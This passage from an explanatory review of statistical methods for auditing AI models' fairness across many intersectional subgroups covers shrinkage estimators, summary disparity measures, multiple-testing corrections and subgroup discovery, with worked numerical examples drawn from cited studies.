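The main objection to all these methods is that pooling makes unusual groups look ordinary, when an auditor is looking for groups that a system treats unusually badly. Suppose the real accuracy for the group of 25 in the first example is 60%, the same as the measured rate. Shrinkage reduces the group's apparent disadvantage from 20 points to 4. It also moves the 95% interval from 44–76%, which excludes the overall rate of 80%, to 69–83%, which includes the overall rate but not the group's real accuracy of 60%.

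The problem is worse when only one group is harmed. Suppose that separate traits predict a model's accuracy perfectly for 383 groups, but that its accuracy for one other group is 10 points below the prediction. Across all 384 groups, the variance of the deviations from the predictions is only 100/384, or 0.26 squared points. If the harmed group has 25 people, the sampling variance of its measured accuracy is about 64 squared points, so its own data get a weight of 0.4% and its estimated shortfall is 0.04 points. Even with 2,500 people, the estimated shortfall would be only about 3 points.

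The smallest groups often belong to the same minority. Evans and colleagues warn that estimates for such a minority will tend to be closer to the average than estimates for other people, and suggest that researchers check for this before they begin. The order of calculations also matters. *MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) measures whether a model's explanations are equally stable across intersectional subgroups. It gives extra weight to the worst-scoring groups only after shrinkage, so a small group with very unstable explanations may already look close to average when the weights are applied.

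Defenders of shrinkage can reply that a raw rate of 60% is weak evidence of low accuracy when an auditor checks many small groups. If true accuracy were 80% in each of 32 groups of 25 people, there would be a 43% chance that at least one group scored 60% or lower. An auditor who always believed the lowest raw rate would often mistake chance variation for a real difference. Shrinkage also weakens as a group's sample grows, and methods that include interactions allow groups to depart from the general pattern.

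Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, used simulated drug trials to test the objection that shrinkage will hide exceptional subgroups. In every scenario, shrinkage had a lower mean squared error than raw subgroup estimates. It was also better at identifying a subgroup in which the drug didn't work. However, each subgroup was defined by a single trait, and trials typically examine only 10 to 30 such subgroups, so the result may not apply to hundreds of small intersectional ones.

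Some of their models use a "horseshoe" prior, which suits rare exceptions better than a single bell curve because it assumes that most subgroups hardly differ but a few may differ greatly. One version assumes that half of the subgroup effects are smaller than 0.02 but 5% are above 0.68, more than twice the 0.3 that the trial's designers expected for the drug overall. An estimate supported by strong evidence can therefore avoid most of the shrinkage. The models that used this prior had lower mean squared errors than simpler ones that analysed one trait at a time, but they were slightly more biased and their intervals were less reliable. The prior also doesn't help a group that has too little data to provide strong evidence.

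Wolbers and colleagues recommend routinely including shrunken estimates in charts of subgroup results. An AI auditor could publish the raw and shrunken estimates with the group's size, and collect more data where the two estimates differ widely. If the auditor in the first example recruits 75 more members of the group and the model's accuracy on them is also 60%, the shrunken estimate falls from 76% to 70%, and its interval, about 64% to 76%, no longer includes the overall rate of 80%.

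## What summary measures are used when there are many groups?

Even good estimates for 80 subgroups rarely settle which of two models is fairer, or whether a new version improves on the last, so auditors reduce them to one or two summary numbers. Each summary measure omits some information, and different measures can rank the same models differently.

### Five measures on the same numbers

Wang and colleagues imagine two possible results for three groups: TPRs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, or of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. If the groups are the same size, five common measures give these scores:

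| Measure | Calculation | 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max difference | Highest − lowest | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Worst-case ratio | Lowest ÷ highest | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Differential fairness (ε) | Natural log of highest ÷ lowest | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| One group against all | Largest distance from the average | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Variance between groups | Sum of squared distances from the average ÷ (number of groups − 1) | 0.143 | 0.130 |

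The middle group does three times as well in the second case, but the first three measures don't change because they depend only on the best- and worst-served groups. The other two use every group but barely change.

Differential fairness, which Foulds and colleagues proposed, is the worst-case ratio on a logarithmic scale. Himmelreich and colleagues give the version for a metric such as the TPR, which must hold for every pair of groups G and H:

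e^−ε ≤ TPR(G)/TPR(H) ≤ e^ε

An ε of 0 means perfect equality, and an ε of 0.22 means that no group's rate is more than 1.25 times another's. A limit on ε for the smallest subgroups also applies to broader groups, because their rates are averages of subgroup rates. The same is true of the max difference.

Ratios and differences can give different impressions of the gap between groups. Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, note that rates of 1% and 2% have the same ratio as rates of 10% and 20%, although the differences are 1 and 10 percentage points. A ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. TPRs of 96% and 98% have a ratio close to 1, but the corresponding miss rates of 4% and 2% have a ratio of 2.

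Ratios are especially unstable when groups are tiny. If a system rejects both members of a group of two, the measured selection rate is zero and ε is infinite. Foulds and colleagues avoid this by adding imaginary people to each group, but the result can depend on how many they add. Suppose the best-treated group has a selection rate of 50%. Adding one accepted and one rejected person to the group of two gives it a rate of 25% and an ε of 0.69. Adding 0.1 of each instead gives a rate of 4.5% and an ε of 2.4.

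Wang and colleagues note that comparing one group against all tends to make minorities look like the exception, because the majority largely determines the average. Suppose a model's TPR is 0.85 for a majority with 90% of the positive cases and 0.65 for a minority with the other 10%. The overall TPR is 0.83, so the minority is 18 points from it and the majority only 2. Some versions multiply each group's deviation by its share of the population, which gives small groups very little influence.

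Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, use maximum subgroup discrepancy, which compares each subgroup's share of the people a system accepts with its share of those it rejects, and reports the largest difference. If women over 60 are 4% of the accepted and 10% of the rejected, their discrepancy is 6 percentage points. The measure needs much less data than a comparison of selection rates, because a tiny group's share is close to zero on both sides and chance can't change it much. For the same reason, a tiny group can hardly affect the score, however badly the system treats it. Němeček and colleagues prove that the measure always selects the same subgroup as one that weights deviations by group size.

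### Chance alone creates a gap

Suppose a model's real TPR is 0.85 for each of 32 groups, and the auditor has 25 positive cases per group. On average, the highest measured TPR will be about 0.98 and the lowest about 0.69, so the auditor should expect a max difference of about 0.29 even though the real one is zero. The expected max difference would be 0.08 with only two groups of that size, and 0.03 with 32 groups of 2,500 positive cases each.

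Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in every summary measure they examined. In their simulations of about 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups, the measures overstated the real disparity more as the number of groups grew. An auditor could therefore judge a model less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands only because there are more languages. A developer might also give up accuracy to close a gap that doesn't exist.

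The errors don't cancel out, because the highest measured rate usually belongs to a group that was lucky in the sample and the lowest to one that was unlucky. The size of the bias in the max difference depends on the real rates, which the auditor doesn't know, so there is no simple correction. For the variance there is an exact formula:

expected measured variance = real variance + average squared standard error

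Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the average squared standard error from the measured variance, and report zero if the result is negative. Empirical Bayes uses the same subtraction to decide how far to shrink estimates. In the example of 32 groups, the average squared standard error is about 0.0051. If the measured variance is 0.0080, the corrected variance is 0.0029, so a group's real TPR typically differs from the average by about 5 percentage points rather than 9.

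The correction works less well for the smallest groups, where the usual formula can give a standard error of zero and leave nothing to subtract. Variance can also be the same whether many groups have small gaps or one group has a large gap. If 31 groups had a TPR of 0.85 and one had 0.55, the variance would again be about 0.003.

Bootstrap intervals for the corrected variance can miss the true value, because bootstrapping resamples data that already contain chance variation and so adds a second layer of noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical real performance, and in 1,000 trials the 95% bootstrap interval never included the true value of zero. They derived a "double-corrected" version that subtracts both layers of noise. Its intervals included the true value more than 99% of the time when the groups were equal, and 93% to 95% when they weren't.

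The researchers also tested this on a model trained on the Adult income data, with eight age bands and five races. Without the corrections, the intervals for the variance in TPR excluded zero, which seemed to show clear disparities by race and by age. The double-corrected intervals included zero, though the smallest age band made up only 0.1% of the test data.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a score called "significant excess", which counts only the part of a gap that chance can't easily explain. The auditor compares each group with everyone else, calculates a 95% interval for the gap, and takes the distance from zero to the nearest end of the interval. If the interval includes zero, the group scores zero. Suppose a group with 25 positive cases has a TPR of 56%, compared with 85% for a very large population. The gap is 29 points, with an interval from about 10 to 48, so the group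 scores about 10. A group with a gap of 8 points and an interval from −6 to 22 scores 0.

The study averages these scores over all groups to compare models, and uses the same idea in training. The average is much less sensitive to noise than the max difference, but it can hide a serious disparity in one group. If the other 31 groups score zero, the group with the 29-point gap raises the average to only 0.3 points. The study acknowledges that a real disparity in a small group may also score zero. A developer could improve the score by testing fewer people, because this widens the intervals.

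### Do the same groups always come last?

A small gap may still matter if the same group does worse every time. Wang and colleagues checked for this in 2022 using California census data on income, with four groups defined by race (Black or white) and sex. They ranked the groups by TPR from 1 (highest) to 4 (lowest) and averaged the ranks over five runs. The last two columns give the ranks of the groups with the lowest and highest base rates (the share of people with a high income).

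| Training method | Max TPR difference (points) | Rank of group with lowest base rate | Rank of group with highest base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 13.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Reweighting the data | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Sequence of cost-weighted classifiers | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Intersectional fairness penalty | 4.7 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Method designed against gerrymandering | 6.7 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
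| Probabilistic mix of models | 18.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The best method reduced the maximum difference by four-fifths, but the group with the highest base rate still ranked above the group with the lowest under every method. A gap of 2.8 points might do little damage in a single system, but Wang and colleagues are more worried about someone who encounters many systems that are each slightly worse for the same group.

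When there are more groups, they suggest measuring how closely the order of the TPRs follows the order of the base rates. They use Kendall's tau, which considers every pair of groups:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order)/all pairs

Suppose four groups have base rates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and TPRs of 0.70, 0.74, 0.72 and 0.78. Five of the six pairs of groups have the same order by base rate and by TPR, and only the middle two groups swap places, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A tau of 1 means the model reproduces the existing hierarchy exactly, 0 means the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means the model reverses the hierarchy.

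In one comparison with many more than four groups, Wang and colleagues found a statistically significant correlation for five of the six methods. The method designed to counter gerrymandering had the smallest max difference, but reweighting did best on rank correlation, so a developer's choice of method would depend on the measure used. The evidence for the correlations is somewhat weaker than it looks because the researchers combined p-values from several runs using a formula that assumes independent tests, but the runs drew on the same dataset.

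Tau ignores the size of the gaps, so it would be 1 even if the TPRs rose by only a hundredth of a point from each group to the next. It therefore supplements the max difference rather than replaces it. Wang and colleagues also recommend choosing some comparisons for their social meaning, as when sociologists compare working-class women with working-class men. They caution against always using white men as the reference group, because doing so can imply that white men are the norm.

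### Measures that allow exceptions

Another response to scarce data is to stop requiring equality for every group. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, argue that a company may almost never deal with some groups, and that guaranteeing fairness for every group could make predictions worse for everyone. If very few people lose out, the company might be able to compensate them directly.

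Probable intersectional fairness is a standard with two settings, ε and δ. Each comparison takes a randomly chosen person and another person who received the same decision, and compares how often their two groups receive that decision. The standard allows the rates to differ by a factor of more than e^ε in at most a share δ of these comparisons.

Himmelreich and colleagues object that this standard permits severe discrimination as long as it affects few people. Suppose a system rejects everyone in a group that makes up 1% of applicants and accepts half of every other group. Only about 2% of comparisons would pair someone in that group with someone outside it. The system would therefore meet the standard with a δ of 2%, even with ε set to zero, although an intersectional audit is supposed to protect small groups like this one.

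Accepting this tolerance lets an auditor calculate an upper limit on intersectional unfairness from marginal groups, which have far more data. In the simplest case, the identity axes are independent both in the population and among people who received the same decision. Molina and Loiseau prove that the ε for subgroups is then at most the sum of the ε values for each axis. If selection rates differ by a factor of 1.25 between races and 1.25 between sexes, they differ by a factor of at most 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56 between subgroups.

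The employer who hired only Black men and white women shows why the second condition matters. Race and sex were independent among the applicants but not among the people hired, because every Black person hired was a man. The marginal ratios were all 1, but the ratio between subgroups was infinite.

Real data rarely meet either condition, so Molina and Loiseau add a penalty for dependence:

ε = sum of the marginal ε values + 2√2 × s/√δ

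Here s is zero when both conditions hold and grows as the axes become more dependent. An auditor can estimate s from the whole sample instead of group by group. But the bound loosens quickly as s grows. With the marginal ratios of 1.25, an s of 0.1 and a δ of 10%, ε is 1.34, which guarantees only that rates differ by less than a factor of 3.8 in 90% of comparisons.

Molina and Loiseau tested the method on 1990 US census data from 2.5 million people, using sets of eight protected attributes, and conceded that their bounds were "not very effective". The plain sum of the marginal values, without the penalty, approximated intersectional unfairness reasonably well, and they improved the approximation by combining some attributes into one where there was enough data. The sum's accuracy depends on the dataset, however. In artificial data where subgroup rates differed but marginal rates were nearly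 equal, it was close to zero and would have missed the unfairness.

Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, borrow a measure from finance that averages the worst part of a distribution. The auditor gives each group a weight, chooses a setting α, and averages the deviations of the worst groups that together hold a share 1 − α of the weight. Suppose there are ten equally weighted groups, one 30 points below the average, one 10 points below and eight 5 points above:

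| α | Groups averaged | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | The worst one | 30 points |
| 0.8 | The worst two | 20 points |
| 0 | All ten | 8 points |

Testing whether the largest deviation exceeds a threshold requires a sample that grows in proportion to the number of groups. With α fixed below its maximum, the researchers' test requires a sample that grows only with the square root of that number. For a hundred times as many groups, their test would require about ten times as many people instead of a hundred times.

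The test needs fewer people because it estimates how much rates vary across all groups instead of estimating each group's rate. It does this using pairs of people from the same group. If members of the same group get the same result more often than chance would predict, the rates must differ between groups. Same-group pairs appear early in a random sample, for the same reason that two people in a room of 23 will probably share a birthday. If the auditor can recruit two people from any chosen group and no group has too much weight, the required sample size doesn't depend on the number of groups.

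Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated how many groups a test could handle with data from 50,000 people and a threshold of 10 points. Beyond about 200,000 groups, no test of the largest deviation can do much better than a coin flip. For their own measure, with α set to 0.9, the limit is about 39 million groups. These are theoretical upper limits, and a practical test may handle far fewer groups.

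The two limits also apply to different questions. Suppose a system treats 999 of 1,000 equally weighted groups identically and is 50 points worse for the other one. With α at 0.9, the score averages that group with 99 others and comes to about half a point. In the researchers' simulations, a fifth of the groups had a selection rate of 5% and the rest had 50%, so the results don't show how well the test detects harm to only a few groups. The researchers acknowledge that the test could overlook rare groups that are missing from the sample. An auditor could use the test to check for widespread unfairness, but not to certify that no group is badly treated.

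### Levelling down

Any measure that only compares groups with each other can improve when the best-served group gets worse results and no group gets better ones. This is called levelling down. Maheshwari and colleagues give an example with two models. The first has a TPR of 0.50 for the worst-served group and 0.60 for the best-served group, and the second has TPRs of 0.65 and 0.95. The first model has the smaller max difference (0.10 against 0.30) and the smaller ε (0.18 against 0.38), but the second is better for both groups.

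Levelling down is easy to miss when there are many groups, because the best- and worst-served groups may be so small that overall accuracy hardly changes. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) attributes levelling down to mathematical convenience, since making a model worse for some people is easier than improving it for others. Improving it may require new data and isn't always possible. The paper argues that fairness methods should instead aim to raise performance for the worst-off groups.

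Maheshwari and colleagues tested four fairness methods on tweets, photographs of faces and written answers to psychological questions. On the photographs, a method called FairGrad increased the false positive rate from 8% to 14% for the best-served group and from 36% to 39% for the worst-served group, yet FairGrad's differential fairness score improved from 0.36 to 0.34. The researchers report that most methods levelled down, but they count a method as levelling down if it made either the best- or the worst-served group worse off than ordinary training did. That includes some methods that helped the worst-served group while slightly harming the best-served, which many people would consider a success.

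They propose a new measure, α-intersectional fairness, that also considers how well the model serves the worst-off group:

unfairness = α × (worst group's error rate) + (1 − α) × (relative term)

The relative term compares the best group's error rate with the worst group's. The published formula divides the first by the second, which penalises equality because the ratio is highest, at 1, when the groups' error rates are equal. The paper's discussion of its own example makes sense only if the term is 1 minus that ratio, but the benchmark scores fit the formula as printed, so they do not reliably show which method is fairest.

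Even the corrected version doesn't solve the problem in the example. The researchers suggest setting α to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, depending on the use. At 0.5, the first model scores 0.35 and the second 0.60, so the model that is worse for both groups still looks fairer. The order reverses only when α is above 0.81. A simpler safeguard is to publish the worst-served group's own TPR, with its error bar, beside whatever measure of inequality the auditor uses. In this example, readers would see that the "fairer" model finds 50% of that group's positive cases and the other finds 65%.

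## How can many groups be tested without false alarms?

A summary measure doesn't show which groups a model serves badly, so an auditor has to test the groups one by one. With enough tests, some groups will fail by chance. If a model is perfectly fair and the auditor runs 100 independent tests at the 5% level, an average of five groups will look badly treated. The probability that at least one will is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Ferrara and colleagues' size-adaptive test also has this problem.

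### Two standard corrections

Each test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the group had no real disparity. With the Bonferroni correction, the auditor flags only groups with a p-value of at most 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false flag at 5% or less, but the threshold becomes very strict when there are many groups.

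The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged groups for which there is in fact no disparity:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the kth p-value with 0.05 × k/m.
3. Find the last p-value that is within its limit. Flag that group and every group with a smaller p-value.

Here are the limits for five groups, with the flagged groups marked:

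| Group | p-value | No correction | Benjamini-Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.05 (flag) | 0.01 (flag) | 0.01 (flag) |
| B | 0.012 | 0.05 (flag) | 0.02 (flag) | 0.01 |
| C | 0.021 | 0.05 (flag) | 0.03 (flag) | 0.01 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.05 (flag) | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

An auditor would flag four groups with no correction, three with Benjamini-Hochberg and one with Bonferroni. Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni but raises the limit after each group it flags, to 0.05/4 for the second group and 0.05/3 for the third. It would flag both A and B, because the second-smallest p-value, 0.012, is just under the second limit of 0.0125.

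The false discovery rate describes the flagged groups as a whole. If an auditor flags 40 groups while holding that rate at 5%, up to about two of them will be false alarms on average, most likely those with p-values near the cutoff.

### What each error costs

If software that warns hospital staff about sepsis often misses cases in one group, and an auditor fails to flag that group, its patients will go on being treated late. Roy and colleagues cite evidence that survival in septic shock falls by about 7.6% for each hour that effective treatment is delayed after blood pressure drops. If the auditor flags a group by mistake, the hospital might lower the alert threshold for its members, who would then get unnecessary antibiotics and blood tests. Staff who see too many false alerts may also start to ignore real ones.

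Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, argue that wrongly flagging a group usually does less damage than wrongly certifying that a model works well for it. They therefore limit the false discovery rate when flagging groups, but limit the chance of even one error when certifying them. That seems right for an internal check, where a flag leads to a closer look. If a flag leads to a fine or a lawsuit, the stricter standard may suit flags as well.

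### Why testing only the largest gap misleads

Testing only the largest gap still requires a correction for multiple comparisons, because the auditor has in effect searched every pair of groups to find it. In the earlier example of 32 groups with identical real TPRs and 25 positive cases each, chance alone produced measured TPRs as far apart as 0.98 and 0.69. An ordinary test of those two groups, as if the auditor had picked them in advance, gives a p-value of about 0.006, but the Bonferroni limit for all 496 pairs is 0.0001.

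The largest gap also tends to involve the smallest group, where the evidence is weakest. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, audited a classifier that flags harmful TikTok videos, using 790 clips in Vietnamese, English or a language that software couldn't identify. The largest gap in false positive rates was 7.97 percentage points, between the clips in an unidentified language and the English ones. The classifier wrongly flagged 2 of 12 harmless clips in the first group and 4 of 46 in the second (p = 0.59). In a simulation, the test detected a real gap of that size only 11% of the time. None of the six comparisons between languages was significant, with or without Holm's correction.

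Subasi and Chudziak then tested an earlier stage, for which they could use all 790 clips. The classifier reads only the first 64 word fragments of a clip's speech and on-screen text, and Vietnamese needs more fragments than English for the same amount of text. The median Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text, compared with 76% for English. The corrected p-value for this difference depends on which tests the auditor corrects together. It was 0.042 when the researchers corrected the four tests at this stage as one family, but would have been about 0.13 if they had included the six from the decision stage. They didn't show that the lost text changed any decisions.

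Roy and colleagues found the same mismatch between the size of a gap and the evidence for it in simulated patient data for 16 diseases. Combinations of race and insurance had the largest average gap in equalized odds (0.70), but the smallest such subgroup had only three positive cases on average. By the researchers' formula, the audit could reliably detect only gaps of at least 1.02, but the largest possible gap is 1. A smaller gap of 0.19 between people with and without secure access to food was significant for all 16 diseases.

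### When groups overlap

Black women under 25 also count as Black women, women and people under 25. If the model happens to make many errors on the young Black women in a sample, all of those groups look worse. If a group of 100 people contains a smaller group of 80, the chance variations in their measured rates have a correlation of √(80/100), or about 0.89, so the second test adds little new information. Even groups with no members in common have related results if the auditor compares them all with the same reference group.

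Bonferroni's guarantee still holds, but the correction is stricter than necessary because it allows for more separate chances of error than there are. The original guarantee for Benjamini-Hochberg assumes independent tests. Cherian and Candès prove that, in large samples, it also holds for overlapping groups if the metric is a yes or no for each person and the auditor knows the reference rate exactly. They expect it to hold more widely. A stricter version, Benjamini-Yekutieli, works for any kind of dependence. It divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m, which is 2.28 for five groups, so the auditor in the example above would flag only group A.

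### Bounds that hold for every group at once

An auditor who wants to certify that a model works well needs a limit on how badly it could be doing for each group, and all the limits must be correct together. Cherian and Candès calculate such limits with a bootstrap:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit data, with replacement.
2. For each group, calculate how far its gap in the new sample exceeds the original gap. Multiply the result by a factor that stops the smallest groups from dominating.
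3. Record the largest result across all groups.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times, and find the value t that the largest result exceeds in only 5% of the samples.
5. Use t to set a margin of error for every group.

Each new sample changes overlapping groups together, so t automatically takes the overlap into account. With the settings that the researchers recommend for most uses, the margin for a group that makes up a share q of the data is

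margin = t × σ × max(q, 0.01)^1.5/q²

where σ is the standard deviation of the metric. For groups above 1% of the data, the margin shrinks with the square root of group size, as an ordinary standard error does. Below 1% it grows much faster. If the margin is 5 percentage points for a group with 4% of the data, it is 10 points at 1% and 40 points at 0.5%. The bounds are still valid for such small groups, but they are nearly useless.

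Cherian and Candès tested the method on simulated data with 55 overlapping groups, with 200 trials per sample size. They aimed for all the bounds to be correct in 90% of trials. The last column gives the share of adequately served groups that the auditor could certify.

| People in the audit | Trials with every bound correct | Adequate groups certified |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 15% |
| 400 | 84.5% | 43% |
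| 1,600 | 88% | 74% |

They also tested a simpler version that gives only a yes or no for each group. In the hardest case, where every group was exactly at the limit of acceptable performance, auditors aiming for a 10% chance of any false certificate would have issued at least one in 17% of trials with 400 people and in 9.5% of trials with 1,600. The guarantee is therefore only approximate when samples are modest, and small audits certify very little.

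To flag groups, the researchers calculated a p-value for each one and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. On census income data, the false discovery rate was well below the 10% target at every sample size. In the COMPAS data, they looked for groups whose false positive rate was at least 5 percentage points above average. They flagged nearly every subgroup of defendants under 25, a pattern that an audit by race alone would have missed.

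They also looked for groups in which unusually few of the people labelled high-risk went on to reoffend, and flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25. These flags may reflect a single problem, since each group contains the next. But Benjamini-Hochberg counts them as three discoveries, and its limits loosen as discoveries accumulate, which leaves more room for false flags elsewhere.

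### Audits without resampling

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, avoid the bootstrap by asking how much an auditor would have to reweight the data to make a disparity disappear. Suppose a system fails 10 of the 25 people in a group, or 40%, and the failure rate for everyone else is 20%. At first each of the 25 has a weight of 1/25, or 4%. To bring the group's rate down to 20%, the auditor must cut the weight of each failure to 2% and raise that of each success to 5.33%. The test statistic is

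−2 × sum of log(25 × weight) = −2 × (10 log 0.5 + 15 log 1.333) = 5.23

Uneven weights make the statistic larger. In large samples, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution, which here gives a p-value of 0.011 for a test of whether the group's failure rate is higher than 20%.

The simulated audits covered 2,000 to 8,000 people and 2, 5 or 10 separate groups, with 2,000 audits for each setting. The method's 95% confidence regions contained the true values in 93.7% to 95.5% of audits, depending on the setting, compared with 89.4% to 93.3% for the bootstrap. However, the comparison used Cherian and Candès's first version of the bootstrap, which lacks the adjustment for group size. With 4,000 people and 10 groups, the simulation took 50 minutes with the bootstrap, 28 minutes with empirical likelihood and about two seconds with a faster approximation.

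For flagging, the researchers again used Benjamini-Hochberg, and the false discovery rate never exceeded 1.7% in their simulation, which had only two groups. Their proof covers only groups that don't overlap, but the groups they audited in COMPAS do. Like the standard error formula, the method also fails when a system rejects every member of a tiny group, because no reweighting can produce a selection rate above zero. A more serious flaw is that the published procedure certifies a model as fair whenever it doesn't detect a disparity, so small samples make certification more likely, as they can with the optimist's test.

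Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, use the same approach to test whether a disparity is larger than a tolerable amount. In the example of 25 people, the disparity is 20 points. If the auditor tolerates 10 points, they test whether the real failure rate exceeds 30%, and the p-value rises from 0.011 to 0.14.

They offer a strict test for formally declaring a violation and more sensitive ones for early warning. To compare the tests, they simulated 1,000 people in 26 separate groups, about 38 per group, and ran each audit 100 times with Benjamini-Hochberg at 5%. The tolerance was 0.25 standard deviations. In the last two columns, half the groups had a disparity of 0.5 and the other half were exactly at the tolerance.

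| Test | Audits with a false flag when no group exceeded the tolerance | Violating groups detected | Share of flags that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0% to 5% | 18.5% | 4.4% |
| Most sensitive | 26% to 90% | 57.7% | 15.5% |

The sensitive test found seven or eight of the 13 violating groups on average, compared with two or three for the strict one. An organisation that can investigate each warning with little effort might accept more false alarms in return. But part of the sensitive test compares two random halves of the same group, which provides no information about how the system treats that group. As a result, each test of a group well within the tolerance has about a 5% chance of a false alarm before any correction, however much data the auditor collects. With the strict test, the chance of a false alarm for such groups falls towards zero as the auditor collects more data.

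On COMPAS, the strict test showed with 90% confidence that a high-risk label was correct more often for Black defendants than for white defendants, by at least 2.51 points. An auditor who tolerates a gap of 1 point would declare a violation, but one who tolerates 3 points would not. The researchers call this bound stronger than Cherian and Candès's 1.87 points, but they used 2,174 defendants rather than the 2,525 in that study, so the method may not explain the whole difference. The researchers' confidence intervals for smaller COMPAS subgroups are not corrected for the number of groups.

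### Searching for groups that nobody listed

All these procedures need a list of groups to test. In subgroup discovery, an algorithm instead searches combinations of recorded traits for the group a model serves worst. That group's poor results will partly reflect chance, so the auditor must check them on group members whose data weren't used in the search.

*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) splits each dataset into four equal parts, one each for training the model, searching for groups, testing significance and evaluating the results. Its algorithm searches all groups defined by up to four traits and scores each by how far its AUROC, or another measure of ranking quality, falls below the overall figure. It skips all narrower versions of a group if even the worst possible subset couldn't score higher than the groups already found. In one case this cut the search from about 20 hours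 to 12 minutes.

To test a group, the researchers draw 1,000 random sets of people from the validation data, each matching the group's size and share of positive cases. The p-value is the share of those sets with a gap at least as large as the group's. Because the groups overlap, they use the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction for multiple tests. The table compares a basic search, which looks only for the largest gap in AUROC, with the full method, which also favours larger groups with a balanced mix of positive and negative cases.

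| Dataset (people) | Average size of top five, basic search | Significant, basic search | Average size of top five, full method | Significant, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census (199,523) | 25 | 1 of 5 | 6,753 | 99 of 100 |
| Adult (48,842) | 27 | 0 of 5 | 6,492 | 77 of 100 |
| Bank (45,211) | 22 | 0 of 5 | 311 | 22 of 100 |
| Credit (30,000) | 24 | 0 of 5 | 1,506 | 38 of 100 |
| Approval (690) | 29 | 0 of 5 | None found | 0 of 41 |

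An auditor who relied on the basic search would have reported 25 groups for these datasets, 24 of which failed the test. The full method's results are more reliable, but it ranks large groups so highly that its top five on the Adult dataset contained, on average, more than half of the people searched. Small intersectional subgroups are therefore unlikely to reach the top.

The significance test is also less strict than it appears. If none of the 1,000 random sets has a gap as large as the observed one, the p-value is recorded as zero, which counts as significant under any correction for multiple testing. The real value could easily be 0.001, which is above the strictest Benjamini-Yekutieli limit for 100 groups, about 0.0001. Drawing more random sets would fix this.

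Siegl and colleagues also planted a problem by reversing the model's scores for a group of 54 people, which lowered the group's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.1. When the full method searched by AUROC, it ranked groups that closely matched the planted one at the top, but it missed the planted group when it used two other measures. Few real failures are that extreme, so the test provides little evidence about how well the method finds moderate ones.

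### Choosing which cases to check next

In active auditing, auditors choose each new case based on the answers so far, instead of collecting all their data before they start. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) consider an outside auditor who can submit profiles to a company's model but can't inspect it. The auditor wants to know the largest difference in selection rates between any two groups.

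The auditor could learn a copy of the whole model and measure the copy, but this takes more queries than necessary and could expose the company's trade secrets. Submitting random profiles from each group estimates the gap but doesn't reveal which kinds of people the gap affects. Ajarra and Basu's algorithm, ALeBi, learns only how the model's decisions compare between groups. It builds on a technique that keeps every hypothesis consistent with the answers so far and queries cases where those hypotheses disagree.

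For simple enough comparisons, the number of queries grows with the logarithm of the precision required, so making the estimate ten times as precise adds a roughly fixed number of queries. For complex ones, it can take about ten times as many queries. A proposed version of the method handles companies that falsify answers to look fair, and works if each answer has less than a 50% chance of being false. But the method measures only selection rates. To measure a TPR, the auditor would also need data on true outcomes, which the company's model can't provide.

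Testing repeatedly as data come in also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor collects data in five equal batches, runs an ordinary 5% test on all the data so far after each one, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. Some sequential tests remain valid however often the auditor checks the results.

### Name a few groups or search them all?

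An auditor who uses a Bonferroni correction and wants an 80% chance of detecting a given gap needs about 1.5 times as many people per group to test five groups as to test one. Testing all 14,039 groups in Himmelreich and colleagues' European example takes about 3.8 times as many people per group as testing one. That increase is modest given the number of groups, but a group with only a dozen members in the whole dataset has too few people to allow it. Searching every possible group can also be computationally infeasible.

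Naming groups beforehand reduces the data needed and makes the results easier to act on. An auditor can choose groups with a history of exclusion, such as Black women in manufacturing jobs, and explain why a disparity would matter. The auditor has to choose them before seeing the results, because looking for large gaps first and then finding social reasons to test them amounts to searching every group. However, the list may omit the people being harmed. Roy and colleagues had planned significance tests only for single axes, so they had no p-values for the combinations of race and insurance, which showed the largest gaps in their data. A company that writes its own list could also leave out the groups it expects to do badly.

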